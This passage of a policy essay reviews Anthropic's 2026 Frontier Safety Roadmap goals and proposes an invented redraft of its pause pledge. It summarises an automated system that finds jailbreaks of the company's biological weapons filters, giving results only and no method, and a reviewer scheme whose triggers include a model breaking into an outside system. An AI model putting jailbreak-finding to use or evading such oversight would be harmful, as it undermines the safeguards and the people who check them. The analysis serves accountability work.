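Anthropic has used several of these features since February 2026 in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company doesn't treat the goals as commitments, and Mowshowitz responded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "We need new words for things". Under its policy, Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't meet it, and it must discuss missed goals in its Risk Reports.

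Anthropic sets the goals and grades itself on them. It often notes how confident it is of reaching a goal. When it completes or meaningfully changes a goal, it moves the old wording to an archive, *Previous goals* (2026), and records the change in a dated log on the Roadmap (2026). By 19 October 2026 it had closed the following goals.

| Goal | Due in 2026, unless stated | Result | Qualification |
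|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April | Two begun, as logged on 2 April | None |
| Study how long to keep customers' data | 1 April | Finished on 29 March | The study is internal, and Anthropic set no further goal |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July | Declared met on 8 July | The log doesn't give the proposals' publication date |
| Take the two security projects to their next stage | 15 May for one, later moved to 30 September; 30 September for the other | Marked complete on 30 September | Anthropic put little work into physical security |
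| Beat outside hackers at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October | Anthropic judged the result itself |
| Check training against Claude's constitution | 1 October | Retired on 19 October | Anthropic did less testing than it had intended |

The jailbreak goal was the clearest success. Anthropic wanted an internal method that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties it had run from April to September, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and matched it in the other. The system took a day or two, while the bounties had lasted weeks or months.

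That result is impressive and came almost three months early, but outsiders can't check it yet. Anthropic has promised a fuller account but hasn't set a date. The goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only the biological filters. Comparing the best entries also doesn't show whether the system found as many different weaknesses as the human participants did.

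Anthropic softened its goal for updating the public version of Claude's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave, and later retired the goal. In February the company had promised to update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it "clarified" that the 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic rewrote the constitution in January and deployed the first model trained on it in May, the public might not see the new version until August, instead of April. There is a reasonable case for the change, since a draft matters less until it shapes a working model, but Anthropic didn't make that case in the log.

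Anthropic retired the whole goal 18 days after the deadline. It reported that it had kept the constitution public and assessed its models against it, but had not tested its own arguments about alignment as extensively as planned. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because those checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. Stopping a redundant check may be sensible, but Anthropic only partly met the goal, and the word "retired" plays that down. The Roadmap now has no dated alignment goal.

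Anthropic doesn't describe any goal in the log as missed or failed. Its next Risk Report, due by February 2027, should show whether it counts this goal as a failure. GovAI had warned that Anthropic would judge its own progress, and the labels it has chosen support that warning. Anthropic is still candid enough in the entries for a reader to disagree with the labels, which most of the companies in the climate study were not.

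A company's archive may also not preserve exactly what readers saw. Anthropic's Roadmap of 5 May 2026 gave 15 September as one of the deadlines for the security projects. In July the company noted in its log that this was a typing error and corrected it to 30 September. The correction was harmless and public, but the archived version of the May goal shows only the corrected date.

Under one of the newest goals, Anthropic will, by 15 January 2027, either publish a proposal on how governments could control the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. Anthropic can change its mind and still meet the goal, but if it says nothing by the deadline, outsiders can see that it missed the goal.

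### Redrafting a vague pledge

Anthropic's statement that it would "strongly consider" a pause is a good candidate for a redraft. The following invented version still leaves the decision to Anthropic, but would let others see whether it had considered a pause.

1. On the first day of March, June, September and December, an outside reviewer whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints will publish one of three answers about the models Anthropic is training or using: "triggered", "not triggered" or "not enough access to tell".
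2. The answer will be "triggered" if the reviewer cannot rule out that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research, or if a model has broken into an outside system since the last answer.
3. Unless the answer is "not triggered", the chief executive will decide within 14 days whether to pause the training of more capable models, and will publish a signed decision with reasons.
4. If Anthropic pauses, it will publish what work has stopped and what must be true before that work restarts. The reviewer will publish a view on whether the condition holds before the restart.
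5. Anthropic may leave out details that would help an attacker, but it must mark each omission and publish the decision itself on time.
6. Anthropic may weaken or end this pledge only 60 days after publishing the new text with every change marked. It may tighten the pledge at once. Old versions will stay online.

The notice period is deliberately longer than the time allowed for a decision. If the reviewer answered "triggered" on 1 March, the chief executive would have to respond by 15 March. Even if Anthropic announced on 1 March that it was ending the pledge, the pledge would stay in force until 30 April.

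| What Anthropic might do | Current wording | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Never consider a pause | Hidden | Exposed when no decision appears within 14 days |
| Refuse to show the reviewer enough evidence | No reviewer has to look | Exposed by the answer "not enough access to tell" |
| Restart work before it is ready | No stated condition to break | Exposed if the reviewer disagrees that the condition holds |
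| Drop the pledge without announcing it | Visible only to someone who compares versions | Exposed when the next quarterly answer or decision is missing |
| Set a very easy condition for restarting | No condition required | Visible, but not a breach |
| Decide in advance and invent the reasons | Hidden | Still hidden |
| Conceal a model from the reviewer | Hidden | Still hidden unless an insider reports it |

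The redraft would require giving the reviewer continuous access, and a public "triggered" might alarm customers and investors when little had changed. Anthropic has already declared its research threshold met on the basis of models it expects to build, so the reviewer might soon give the same answer every quarter, and people would stop paying attention. The text also doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. The company would keep its pledge even if its chief executive answered every "triggered" with a signed page explaining why it will carry on.
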